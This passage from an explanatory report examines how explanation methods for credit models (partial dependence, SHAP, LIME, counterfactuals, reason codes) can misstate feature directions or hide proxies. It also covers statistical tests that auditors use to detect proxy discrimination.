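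Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, described in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), show the two directions separately. Each line shows how one person's prediction changes as one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. In the paper's model of 156 patients treated for depression, the partial dependence curve showed no difference between cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. For individual patients, the predicted effect of therapy ranged from 3 points better than the drug to 3 points worse on a standard depression scale. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally favoured therapy for married patients and the drug for unmarried ones.

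ICE lines still include unrealistic combinations, so Goldstein and colleagues mark each person's actual value on the line. Parts of a line far from any mark are extrapolation. A plot with one line for each of thousands of cases is also hard to read, as *VINE* (2019) points out.

Crossing lines may reflect noise in the training data. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulate 19 datasets in which the feature has the same effect on everyone, refit the model to each, and hide the real plot among the simulated ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.05).

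The apparent difference between income groups also depends on the scale. In percentage points, ownership seems to affect low-income borrowers more than three times as much as high-income ones (5 against 1.5). In log-odds, the increases are 0.29 and 0.30, so the lines are almost parallel.

### Two SHAP values with opposite signs

SHAP divides one applicant's distance from the average prediction among the features. A high-income owner has a prediction of 6 percent, which is 7.35 points below the average of 13.35. With two features, Shapley's formula gives ownership this share:

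credit to ownership = ½ × [v(own) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(own, high income) − v(high income)]

Here v is the expected prediction when only the features in brackets are known. The first half of the formula measures the change when ownership becomes known before income, and the second half measures the change when ownership becomes known after income. With more features, the formula averages over every possible order.

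There are two ways to calculate v(own). The interventional version fixes housing at "own" and draws incomes from all borrowers, which breaks the link between housing and income. This gives 15.5 percent, the same as partial dependence. The conditional version keeps the link by averaging over only borrowers who own their homes, which gives 9.8 percent.

| High-income owner | Interventional | Conditional |
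|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 13.35% | 13.35% |
| v(own) | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| v(high income) | 5.25% | 5.7% |
| v(own, high income) | 6% | 6% |
| **Credit to ownership** | **+1.45 points** | **−1.625 points** |
| **Credit to income** | **−8.8 points** | **−5.725 points** |
| Total | −7.35 points | −7.35 points |

The model and applicant are the same in both versions, but ownership raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. The conditional figure adds half of each of two changes in the prediction. Learning that the applicant owns a home lowers the expected prediction, because most owners have high incomes, and this contributes −1.775 points. Once income is known, ownership raises the prediction slightly, which contributes +0.15 points.

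The same calculation for all four types of borrower gives housing the following credit:

| Applicant | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| High-income owner | +1.45 | −1.625 |
| Low-income owner | +2.325 | +0.225 |
| High-income renter | −0.925 | +1.175 |
| Low-income renter | −1.8 | +1.275 |

Interventional SHAP gives every owner a positive value and every renter a negative one, and the average gap between the two groups is 3.25 points, the same as with partial dependence. Conditional SHAP values are lower for owners than for renters at both incomes, so a chart of them would suggest that owning a home lowers risk.

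A single SHAP value does not show a feature's direction, even when the analyst knows which version it is. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional value as:

SHAP value = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

In the logistic model with income, ownership has a coefficient of +0.29 and half of the borrowers own, so owners get a SHAP value of +0.145 on the log-odds scale and renters get −0.145. In a model where income lowers risk, an applicant with a below-average income gets a positive SHAP value for income, so the analyst has to compare applicants with different values of a feature to find its direction. Averaging the SHAP values of all borrowers does not work, because the positive and negative values cancel.

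### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a lender drops ownership from its model, and the new model predicts 5.7 percent for everyone with a high income and 21 percent for everyone else. Owners' predictions still average 8.76 percent, because most owners have high incomes. For a high-income owner, conditional SHAP attributes about −2.3 points to ownership, which is half the difference between the overall average prediction of 13.35 percent and the owners' average, while interventional SHAP attributes zero.

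Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model of five-year mortality trained on US health survey data. They left body mass index out of the model, but it still received conditional credit because it was correlated with waist size and other features the model used. They suggest that this property could help detect a model that depends implicitly on an excluded sensitive feature, though they note that simpler correlation analysis can also find surrogates for that feature.

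The credit alone would not establish proxy discrimination, because in the income-only model a lower-income group would receive conditional credit for higher risk even if income carried no proxy weight.

### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They treat the model's inputs as causes and its output as the effect. Changing the housing input to "own" does not change the income input, so an analyst should not adjust the incomes to match. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, had defined it with conditional averages but used unconditional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the unconditional averages should have been the definition, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

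Their experiments are less persuasive than this argument. They compared both versions on linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the distance of its value from its average. The interventional version came closer, but the comparison was circular because that formula is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, identify a problem with conditional SHAP when feature values rarely repeat, as with exact incomes and card balances. If an applicant shares no value with anyone else in the data, any one value identifies the applicant and therefore determines the prediction. Every feature then gets an equal attribution, whatever the model does with it. Averaging over similar borrowers avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the borrowers have to be.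 Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that an auditor could see an attribution to a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Their alternative compares the applicant with one baseline person. If the baseline for the high-income owner is a low-income renter, ownership gets +3.25 points and income gets −17.25. If the baseline is a high-income renter, ownership gets +1.5 and income gets 0. This method never assigns points to a feature the model doesn't use, but the analyst has to justify the choice of baseline.

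Chen and colleagues argue that the question determines whether to use interventional SHAP, which is "true to the model", or conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data". They compared the two on a logistic model of LendingClub defaults by ranking each applicant's features by SHAP value and setting up to ten of the top ones to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, as expected, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value equals the change from setting that feature to its average. The test shows which features affect the score, but many applicants could not make those changes in real life.

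Conditional SHAP did better than interventional SHAP in a test where the goal was to learn about the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took data on 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. Using a model that spreads weight across correlated genes also improved the interventional ranking, so the result depends on the model as well as the version of SHAP.

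Interventional SHAP shares the main weakness of partial dependence, which is that it uses predictions for borrowers with unrealistic combinations of features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that accounts for both the prediction and how common a combination of features is. This method guarantees zero credit only to a feature that affects neither, so a feature the model ignores can still receive credit.

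Recent papers have not settled the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the other aside. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both on four prediction tasks with US census data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. It also states that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, which credit features almost never are.

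The interventional version is the better choice for an analyst who wants to know how a model uses home ownership. Its sign matches the model's behaviour in both income bands, and it gives zero to a feature the model ignores. The conditional version is useful for learning what home ownership suggests about a person's score.

### Which version did the software calculate?

Credit studies do not always make clear whether their SHAP values are interventional or conditional. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP, the usual tool for boosted trees, as interventional, but Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues (2022) describe it as conditional in *Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking*. Part of the confusion may come from changes to the software, which Janzing and colleagues mention in a footnote.

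Melsom and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to a boosted-tree model of 50,000 monthly customer records from a Norwegian bank. The feature for private households received no attribution, although it mattered in the bank's logistic model. The boosted model also included the customer's sector code, from which the household feature was derived. Strictly conditional SHAP values would normally have given the household feature some attribution because of this link, so the published values were probably not strictly conditional.

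The same study found that, among the customers with the least wealth, lack of wealth raised predicted risk more for those with small arrears than for those with large ones. Its authors call this pattern counterintuitive and suspect that it reflects defaults on credit cards, but the data did not include the type of loan.

In *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 307,511 loan applications. They found that SHAP values fell as applicants' external credit scores rose, and concluded that higher scores lower predicted risk. They do not state which version of SHAP they used, but the conclusion probably holds regardless, because these scores were the strongest features in the model. The version matters more for a weak feature correlated with a strong one, as home ownership is with income.

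### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model near one applicant with a simple one. The software makes altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It chooses the linear model that minimises:

error near the applicant + penalty for complexity

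The sign of each coefficient then serves as the feature's local direction. For the high-income owner, suppose the software changes housing and income independently and gives low-income copies half the weight of high-income ones. The coefficient for ownership is then (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 5) / 3, or about +2.7 points. Different weights would give values from 1.5 to 3.25. If the penalty leaves room for only one feature, LIME keeps income and drops ownership.

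The sign of a feature's local effect can change with the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose predicted risk falls slightly as a card balance rises from zero to $500 and then climbs steeply. For a customer with a $400 balance, a narrow neighbourhood gives a negative sign and a wide one gives a positive sign, and both describe the model correctly at their own scale.

In *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025) compared LIME and SHAP on 6,471 bond issuers, of which 50 defaulted. They averaged each feature's contribution over the test sample and treated the sign of the average as the feature's direction. For logistic regression, their tables show opposite signs for 8 of the 16 features, although they write that the two methods were consistent. For a boosted-tree model, the signs differ for 5 features, one of which has an average SHAP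 value that rounds to zero.

A logistic regression of this kind has one coefficient per feature, so the model's complexity cannot explain the disagreement. The disagreement probably arises at least partly from averaging the SHAP values. Positive and negative values largely cancel, so the sign of the average is a poor guide to the coefficient. The study is therefore better evidence against inferring a feature's direction from averaged contributions than against either method.

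### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an application that would reverse the decision. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 22 percent. A low-income owner, at 25 percent, would be approved as a renter (20 percent) or with a high income (6 percent). The first change correctly shows that the model counts ownership against this applicant. If the cut-off were 15 percent, changing ownership would no longer be enough, and the shortest explanation would mention only income, even though the model would still treat ownership the same way.

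Belahcen and Mussard note that many counterfactuals can exist for one applicant and that the nearest may require changes the applicant cannot make. Counterfactuals also do not usually show how much each change contributed. If the low-income owner becomes a high-income renter, the prediction falls by 20.5 points. Housing accounts for 5 of those points if it changes first, but only 1.5 if it changes after income. Shapley's formula averages the two and assigns housing 3.25 points.

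In this case, housing lowers the prediction in either order. How the joint effect is split can matter more in other models. On heart-disease data, Belahcen and Mussard found that an equal split gave cholesterol a positive contribution even though it lowered the prediction. They propose dividing the joint effect according to how it builds up as the features change gradually. This method has limited use for home ownership, because there is no halfway point between renting and owning.

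### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves together, so readers can see each feature's direction from its curve without a separate explanation method. Logistic regression is the simplest case. The pneumonia model in which doctors could spot the asthma effect had curves of this kind. In an additive model, a feature's ICE lines are parallel, and its partial dependence and ALE plots both match its curve up to a constant.

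Such a model would fit the 2,000 borrowers well, since ownership adds almost the same amount to the log-odds at both incomes. It would fail in the variant where low-income owners default at 18.5 percent. A single ownership term cannot be positive for one income band and negative for the other, so its coefficient would be close to zero. A term for the combination of income and ownership would fix this, but the analyst would then have to read two terms together.

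Readable curves do not solve the problem of near-duplicate features, whose curves can slope in opposite directions and reverse in a new sample.

### Why none of these directions is causal

Explanation methods use the model's predictions and, in most cases, the recorded features of borrowers. The same data can arise in different ways, and the effect of owning a home depends on which way is the true one. Three possible histories would produce the same 2,000 records:

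| What produced the data | Default rate if everyone owned | Default rate if everyone rented |
|---|---|---|
| High income helps people buy homes and avoid default, and the costs of owning add some risk | 15.5% | 12.25% |
| Owning raises people's income, perhaps because they borrow against the house to start a business, and also adds some direct risk | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Owning has no effect, but an unrecorded trait makes people in each income band more likely both to own and to default | 13.35% | 13.35% |

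The first two rows assume that nothing unrecorded affects both ownership and default. Ownership raises risk in the first case, lowers it in the second and has no effect in the third. The trained model would be identical in all three, and so would its partial dependence, SHAP values and counterfactuals. A larger sample would not show which case is true.

The word "interventional" can mislead, because the interventions that Janzing and colleagues describe change only the model's inputs. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods measure associations, which are causal only under assumptions that are rarely stated and even less often met.

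Randomly assigning a feature would allow a causal reading of its direction. In a randomised drug trial, treatment is unrelated to the patients' other traits, so a model's predictions with and without the drug can estimate its effect. A lender can randomise credit limits but not home ownership.

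## How explanations leave odd signs and proxies out of sight

Most people who see an explanation of a credit model see only a summary, such as a chart of the most important features or a short list of reasons for a rejection. The summary can leave out a feature's direction or the feature itself. Even a complete explanation attributes the model's output only to its inputs, so it does not show whether one of them is a proxy for race or age.

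### Importance charts without signs

SHAP importance charts usually rank features by their average absolute SHAP value across all borrowers. Ignoring the signs stops positive and negative values from cancelling, but it also removes the direction of each feature's effect.

For the 2,000 invented borrowers, the average absolute interventional SHAP value is 8.6 percentage points for income and 1.6 for home ownership. If someone had swapped the codes for "own" and "rent", the model would appear to treat owners as safer, but a bar chart of these averages would look the same. A chart with one dot per borrower, coloured by the feature's value, shows the direction, because readers can see whether the owners' dots lie on the side of higher or lower risk.

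Averaging signed SHAP values can also hide a feature. In the variant where ownership adds 1.5 points for high-income borrowers and subtracts 1.5 for low-income ones, the SHAP value for housing is +0.15 for high-income owners and −0.6 for low-income owners. There are four times as many high-income owners, so the average for all owners is zero. The average absolute value is only 0.24, partly because SHAP assigns income half of an effect that depends on both features. A reader could conclude from either figure that the model barely uses home ownership, although changing it moves every borrower's prediction by 1.5 points.

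### Credit spread over related features

A model can also use several versions of the same information, each of which looks unimportant. Suppose a lender records home ownership from five sources: the application form, a mortgage account, a property-tax record, a home insurance policy and the land registry. If the records almost always agree, a training method that spreads weight evenly might replace one coefficient of 0.29 with five of about 0.06. An owner's SHAP value would fall from 0.145 on the log-odds scale to about 0.03 for each record. On a chart ranking a hundred features by importance, all five might be near the bottom.

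Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, give a similar example from lending. In a logistic model, past mortgage delinquency might explain a rejection, while a machine learning model divides the same history among mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. They suggest that explaining groups of related features could work better than explaining each feature separately.

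For each borrower, the analyst should add up the SHAP values for a group of features before taking the absolute value. For the two near-duplicate balances with coefficients of 2.3 and −1.3, taking absolute values first would make the pair look more than three times as important as it is.

### Proxies under neutral names

In the earlier proxy example, a model without group membership predicts a 12 percent default rate for owners and 15 percent for renters. With equal numbers of each, the average is 13.5 percent, so a renter's SHAP value for housing is +1.5 points. The same model could result if renters default 3 points more often than owners in every group, or if housing is only a proxy for group membership, as in the original example, where members default 10 points more often than non-members.

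If the analyst adds group membership to the model, the explanation for a renter outside the group depends on which history is true:

| Model and history | Credit to renting | Credit to group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Without group membership, either history | +1.5 | None (not an input) |
| With group membership, renters are riskier in both groups | +1.5 | 0 |
| With group membership, only membership matters | 0 | −3.5 |

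The first row correctly describes how the model uses housing, but it would be the same whether all or none of the weight on renting came from renting's role as a proxy. More accurate SHAP values would not help, because the two cases differ in the data on group membership, which the model never received. An explanation that lists only "renting" is therefore not evidence that race had no effect on the feature's weight.

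People who check a list of features for suspicious names may also miss proxies, flagging a postcode but overlooking account age, which the Federal Reserve found to be the main source of the age effect in its model. Blattner and Spiess note that lenders may still want people to review features for proxies, even when software searches for fairer models.

### How lenders calculate reason codes

Rejected applicants in the United States usually receive a few reason codes instead of a chart. Lenders identify the features that lowered the applicant's score most and translate them into short, standard phrases.

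McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe an industry-standard method called points below maximum. For a logistic scorecard, where a higher score means lower risk, the calculation for each feature is:

points lost = coefficient × (best possible value − applicant's value)

The lender ranks the features by points lost and reports the top four or five. SHAP can produce a similar list, but the ranking depends on the reference score. If an applicant scores 600 and the reference is the average score of 675, the SHAP values add up to −75, and some may be positive. If the reference is a perfect score of 850, they add up to −250. In that case, if the model is suitably constrained, none of them is positive, and the ranking resembles one based on points below the maximum.

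An invented scorecard shows how much the reference can matter. It takes 20 points from owners, and the applicant is an owner:

| Feature | Applicant | Best value | Average | Points below maximum | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits used | 80% | 0% | 30% | 40 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 4 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 24 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 years | 20 years | 9 years | 30 | 8 |
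| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 25 | 20 |
| Housing | Owner | Renter | Half own | 20 | 10 |

The applicant loses 147 points and scores 703 out of 850. If the lender reports the four largest losses from the maximum, the notice does not mention housing. If the lender measures losses against the average applicant instead, housing becomes the fourth reason and account age drops out, even though the model is the same.

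If the cut-off is 710, the missing reason is also enough to change the decision, because the same applicant would score 723 as a renter. Other owners lose 20 points too, but housing appears on their notices only if they have few larger deductions. Someone studying the lender's notices could therefore greatly underestimate how often ownership contributed to a rejection.

Reason codes can also hide the direction of a listed feature's effect. According to Blattner and Spiess, US rules do not require a lender to state whether a value was too high or too low, and the official sample reasons include "Length of residence". Most applicants would take this to mean they had not lived at their address long enough, even if the model penalised long residence.

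### How often the reasons disagree

McBurnett and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax compared reasons from several models in a paper for an Edinburgh conference. Their benchmark was Equifax's own neural network, which forces each feature to keep the direction found in an initial analysis of the data.

| Compared with the constrained network | Outcome predicted | Features | Reasons that differed |
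|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression used as a stand-in to explain it | Any loan 120 days past due, US consumers | 30 in both | 95% |
| Unconstrained neural network | Subprime car loan 90 days past due, US consumers | 56 in both | 99.79% |
| Unconstrained boosted trees | Personal loan 90 days past due, customers of a European lender | 30 and 80 | Not reported |

The unconstrained network gave higher scores to people with more debt past due. McBurnett and colleagues attribute this to collinearity, which is plausible in a model with many features about late payment. Under the points-below-maximum method, such a model takes points from customers for having *too little* past due. A notice that gave "amount past due" as a reason would lead them to pay off the debt, which would lower their scores.

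For the boosted trees, the paper gives one customer as an example rather than a disagreement rate. The feature that raised this customer's score most was the ratio of the loan payment to income, so the model appeared to reward a heavier payment burden. The trees and the constrained network ranked borrowers almost equally well (Gini statistics of 0.424 and 0.421), so comparing their accuracy would not have exposed the odd direction.

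The disagreement rates are less alarming than they look. They count two lists as different even if the same reasons appear in a different order, and they treat near-duplicates as different reasons. For one consumer, the constrained network listed the number of 30-day delinquencies and the logistic model listed the number of accounts 30 days delinquent, but McBurnett and colleagues count no reason in common. Some disagreement is also expected, because two models that score people differently should give different reasons.

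Equifax has a commercial interest in the result, and the paper judges each feature's direction by the pattern the feature showed before modelling. A direction can correctly reverse once other features are included, as it did for ownership among the 2,000 borrowers. The study is good evidence that unconstrained models can give customers misleading reasons, but it does not show how often this happens.

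### Which features keep their rank

Chance can also affect which features get onto a short list. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 2005 records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Lin and Wang ranked 79 features in each model by total absolute SHAP value.

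| Feature | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96 models, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 2nd in 93 models, 1st or 3rd in the rest |
| Amount paid in September | From 3rd to 7th |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late in April | 79th in all 100 models |

Overall agreement was high, with a Kendall's W of 0.9775 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This average hides how unstable the middle ranks were. The models were also almost equally accurate, so a lender would have no strong reason to prefer one that ranked revolving credit 15th over one that ranked it 61st.

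Even a list of the top four features would vary between models, since the amount paid in September fell outside the top four in 22 of the 100. Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine features with unstable ranks more closely before using them in explanations to customers. Their study covers one dataset and overall rankings, so it does not measure how often an individual customer's reasons would change. It also uses absolute values, so it does not show whether any feature changed direction.

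A moderately predictive feature such as home ownership could easily fall in the middle of the ranking, where positions are unstable. An auditor who inspects only the ten highest-ranked features might examine it in one version of a model and miss it in the next, even if the lender changed only the random seed.

### Testing explanation tools on rejected applicants

Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, to test whether explanation tools identify the features that matter in a model. They used US credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017 to evaluate tools from seven companies and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. They published the first version of the study in April 2022. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a follow-up analysis of what machine learning means for market practice and regulation.

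To test rejection reasons, the researchers used each tool to pick four features as possible reasons why a boosted-tree model would have rejected each of 3,000 people for a credit card. They then looked for other applicants with similar values on those features. If the features explain the rejection, the model should reject most of these applicants too. In a second test, the researchers changed the four features, generally in the favourable direction, and counted how many rejected applicants the model would now approve.

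| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Approved after the changes, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% |

Lower numbers are better in the first and third numeric columns. SHAP did well when the tools kept the signs and chose the features that raised predicted risk most. Tools that ranked features by absolute SHAP value did worse on the complex models, with about a fifth of the neighbours accepted. An absolute ranking can list a feature that helped the applicant among the reasons for rejection, so dropping the sign can make a rejection notice wrong as well as remove detail from a chart.

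Even with the best tools, changing the four features they identified would have reversed the decision for at most 15 percent of applicants, so in one sense most of the decision remained unexplained. The complex models had hundreds of features, each with a small weight. Blattner and Spiess suggest that reducing such a model to four reasons may lose more information than reducing a simple one.

Good tools also produced different results. On the complex models, two tools that used signed SHAP values had an average of only 1.8 of the four features in common. The overlap rose to 2.25 when the researchers grouped features by the kind of information they contained, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, so part of the difference came from selecting different but related features.

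The tests had no known correct answers, so they can show that one tool does better than another but not that it found the true causes of default. They were also poorly suited to catching odd directions because the data provider had masked some feature descriptions, which limited the companies' use of their knowledge of lending.

### Finding the features behind group gaps

Blattner and Spiess also asked which features drove differences between minority and other applicants. The models did not use race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated minority status for the analysis. At cut-offs meant to keep the predicted default rate of approved applicants at 5 percent, most models approved minority applicants at roughly 0.7 times the rate of others.

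The best tools combined how strongly a feature was related to minority status with how much the model relied on it. When the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of the features these tools identified, the gap shrank considerably. Pairs of the best tools often had at least five of ten features in common.

Tools that considered only a feature's link to minority status did poorly. A feature can differ greatly between groups and still have little effect on the score. Tools that removed one feature at a time and measured the change also did poorly, probably because correlated features compensated for the missing one.

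These results show that tools can find features that contribute to a group gap, which an ordinary importance chart cannot do because it contains no information on groups. But such a feature is not necessarily a source of proxy discrimination. In the example with equal numbers of owners and renters, about 29 percent of group members own homes, compared with 62 percent of non-members. Housing therefore raises members' average predicted risk by about 1 percentage point relative to non-members. That figure is the same whether the 3-point weight on renting comes from renters' own higher risk or entirely from the association between renting and group membership.

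### How legal experts read credit explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on European data protection law to judge explanations of a rejected loan application. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's internal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The model was a random forest trained on the corrected version of the German Credit data. The experts could assume that the bank's explanations were honest, although in practice people can make explanations misleading on purpose.

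The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Most did not think the explanations would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One praised a contrastive (counterfactual) explanation for showing customers how to improve their chances, but found it hard to see how anyone could use it to assess the risk of discrimination, and wrote that "at least this explanation didn't help".

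The SHAP charts made feature directions harder to read. Each applicant's explanation came as two charts, one for "good credit" and one for "bad credit". The first went from an average of 0.7 down to 0.32, and the second from 0.3 up to 0.68. A feature that counted against the applicant therefore had a negative value in one chart and a positive value in the other. Two experts thought these explanations could mislead people.

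The chart for the whole model showed how much each feature contributed on average, but not whether a higher account balance raised or lowered risk. It seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve the chance of approval, which at least one expert doubted.

No one is reported to have commented on a stranger direction in the contrastive explanation. The rejected applicant had no checking account, and both suggested routes to approval included having an overdrawn one. One route also required a guarantor, and the other required three or more dependants instead of two or fewer. Favouring an overdrawn account over none may reflect a real pattern in the dataset, where loans to borrowers without an account often went bad. Still, few banks would advise a customer to open an account and overdraw it, or to take on more dependants.

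This is weak evidence that experts overlook odd signs. Only six experts answered questions about this type of explanation, and the questionnaire covered clarity, completeness and legal rights, not whether each direction made sense. Some may have noticed the overdrawn account and written about something else. A lender that wants reviewers to catch odd signs would do better to ask about them explicitly.

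## Testing features and models for proxies

An auditor who knows which borrowers belong to a protected group can test for proxies instead of guessing at them from an explanation of the model. The simplest tests measure how well a feature predicts group membership. Others examine how the model uses that information, or whether the feature still predicts default among people in the same group. A feature can pass one test and fail another, so an audit's result depends heavily on which test the auditor chooses.

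### How much a feature reveals about a group

In the earlier example, a protected group makes up 20 percent of owners and 50 percent of renters. With equal numbers of each, it makes up 35 percent of all borrowers. Auditors commonly measure such a link in one of these ways:

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Between renting and membership it is 0.31.
- Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing a borrower's housing removes about 8 percent of the uncertainty about membership.
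- AUC is the chance that a random member ranks above a random non-member when the feature serves to predict membership. Guessing gives 0.5, and housing gives 0.66.

Mutual information can pick up relationships that correlation misses. If most group members had middle incomes, for example, the correlation between income and membership might be close to zero.

None of these measures has an agreed cut-off. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners said they kept green, yellow and red lists of variables and complained that regulators gave them no concrete guidance.

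### Recovering gender from Taiwanese credit data

An auditor can also try to predict group membership from all the features at once. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed gender from the Taiwanese credit-card records that Lin and Wang had used, then trained models to predict it from the remaining features. They ran twelve configurations, combining two types of model (logistic regression and boosted trees), three ways of compensating for the small number of defaults, and feature sets with and without personal details such as age and marital status.

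The highest AUC for predicting gender was 0.65. The abstract attributes this score to "purely non-sensitive and financial features", but the results report that configurations with age and marital status predicted gender better than those without them, so 0.65 probably overstates how well balances and payments alone predict gender. Among the financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill contributed most.

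An AUC of 0.65 is clearly better than guessing but far too low to identify individuals. It is slightly below the AUC from housing alone in the invented example.

Navya and colleagues go beyond their evidence in concluding that the default models discriminate through proxies. The models that predict gender were trained separately, so their AUC shows that the data contain information about gender, not that a default model uses it. The default models treated men and women almost alike by three standard measures. In one configuration, the ratio of favourable outcomes between the two groups was 0.99.

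The study also compares SHAP values for men and women and finds the largest difference for age. But such a difference can arise because the men and women in the data differ in age, even if the model treats everyone of the same age identically.

### Finding where a group is concentrated

Measures that average over all borrowers can miss a feature that strongly predicts group membership for a few people. Suppose a lender records each applicant's bank, and 1 percent of applicants use a small bank that mainly serves one immigrant community. The community makes up 20 percent of all applicants but 85 percent of those who use that bank. The correlation between using the bank and belonging to the community is only 0.16, and the AUC for predicting membership from bank use is 0.52.

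Sharma's test, from November 2026, looks for such concentrations:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions. For housing, each answer is a region. For income, the auditor might use ten bands with equal numbers of borrowers.
2. Calculate the group's share of the borrowers in each region, and take the highest share.
3. Choose B, the strength of evidence required to call the feature a proxy.
4. Compare the highest share with the threshold T:

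T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all borrowers, and B is how many times as likely a group member must be to fall in the region as a non-member. With B = 19 and π = 0.2, the overall odds of membership are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 4.75, or a share of 4.75 / 5.75 = 0.826. The small bank's 85 percent exceeds this threshold, so the test would classify the applicant's bank as a proxy.

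The formula makes the test equally strict for large and small groups. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would instead require a B of 4.75 for a group that makes up 80 percent of borrowers, 19 for one that makes up half, and 614 for one that makes up 3 percent.

The auditor also has to choose the size of the regions. Large regions dilute a small concentration. Small ones produce high shares by chance; for example, the share in a region with one borrower is always 0 or 100 percent. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the highest share.

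Sharma compared the test with several average measures in simulations with 10,000 records and a group share of 20 percent. The table shows results for three features, all at a strength setting of 40.

| How the feature relates to membership | Highest share | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Members are concentrated in one pocket | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
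| Members are concentrated in a value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three features exceed the 0.826 threshold, but AUC and correlation barely detect the pocket. Mutual information does respond to it, so the pocket is weaker evidence against that average measure. The low scores for the rare value are also defensible, because that feature reveals almost nothing about 99 percent of people. They are a problem only if the auditor cares about how a model might treat the other 1 percent. At a strength setting of 19, the highest shares averaged 0.74 to 0.81, slightly below the threshold.

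The choice of B can determine whether a feature counts as a proxy. In census data from California, Sharma found that people in the category "some other race" made up 11.7 percent of the sample but at least 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. With B = 3, the threshold is 28 percent and education counts as a proxy. With B = 19, the threshold would be about 72 percent and education would easily pass. Sharma suggests that lenders calculate B for features they already accept, such as credit scores, and use it as a reference point. This keeps decisions consistent but also makes the standard depend on past judgments.

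Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. It has a commercial interest in a test that lets lenders document why they kept a feature.

### A weak link can explain a feature's whole weight

In the example with owners and renters, renting would pass Sharma's test. About 71 percent of group members rent, compared with 38 percent of non-members, so renting has a B of only about 1.9. Even if the required B were 3, the group would have to make up 62 percent of renters for renting to fail, and it makes up only 50 percent.

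Yet in the version of that example where owning has no effect of its own, the feature's entire weight comes from its link to the group. That link is modest, but combined with the 10-point gap in default rates, it gives the feature a weight of 3 points.

The test can also flag a feature as a proxy when its weight is unrelated to the group. If the accounts in a credit file are 45 years old on average, the file almost certainly belongs to an older person. Average account age would therefore count as a proxy for age, even if old accounts predicted low risk equally well among people of the same age.

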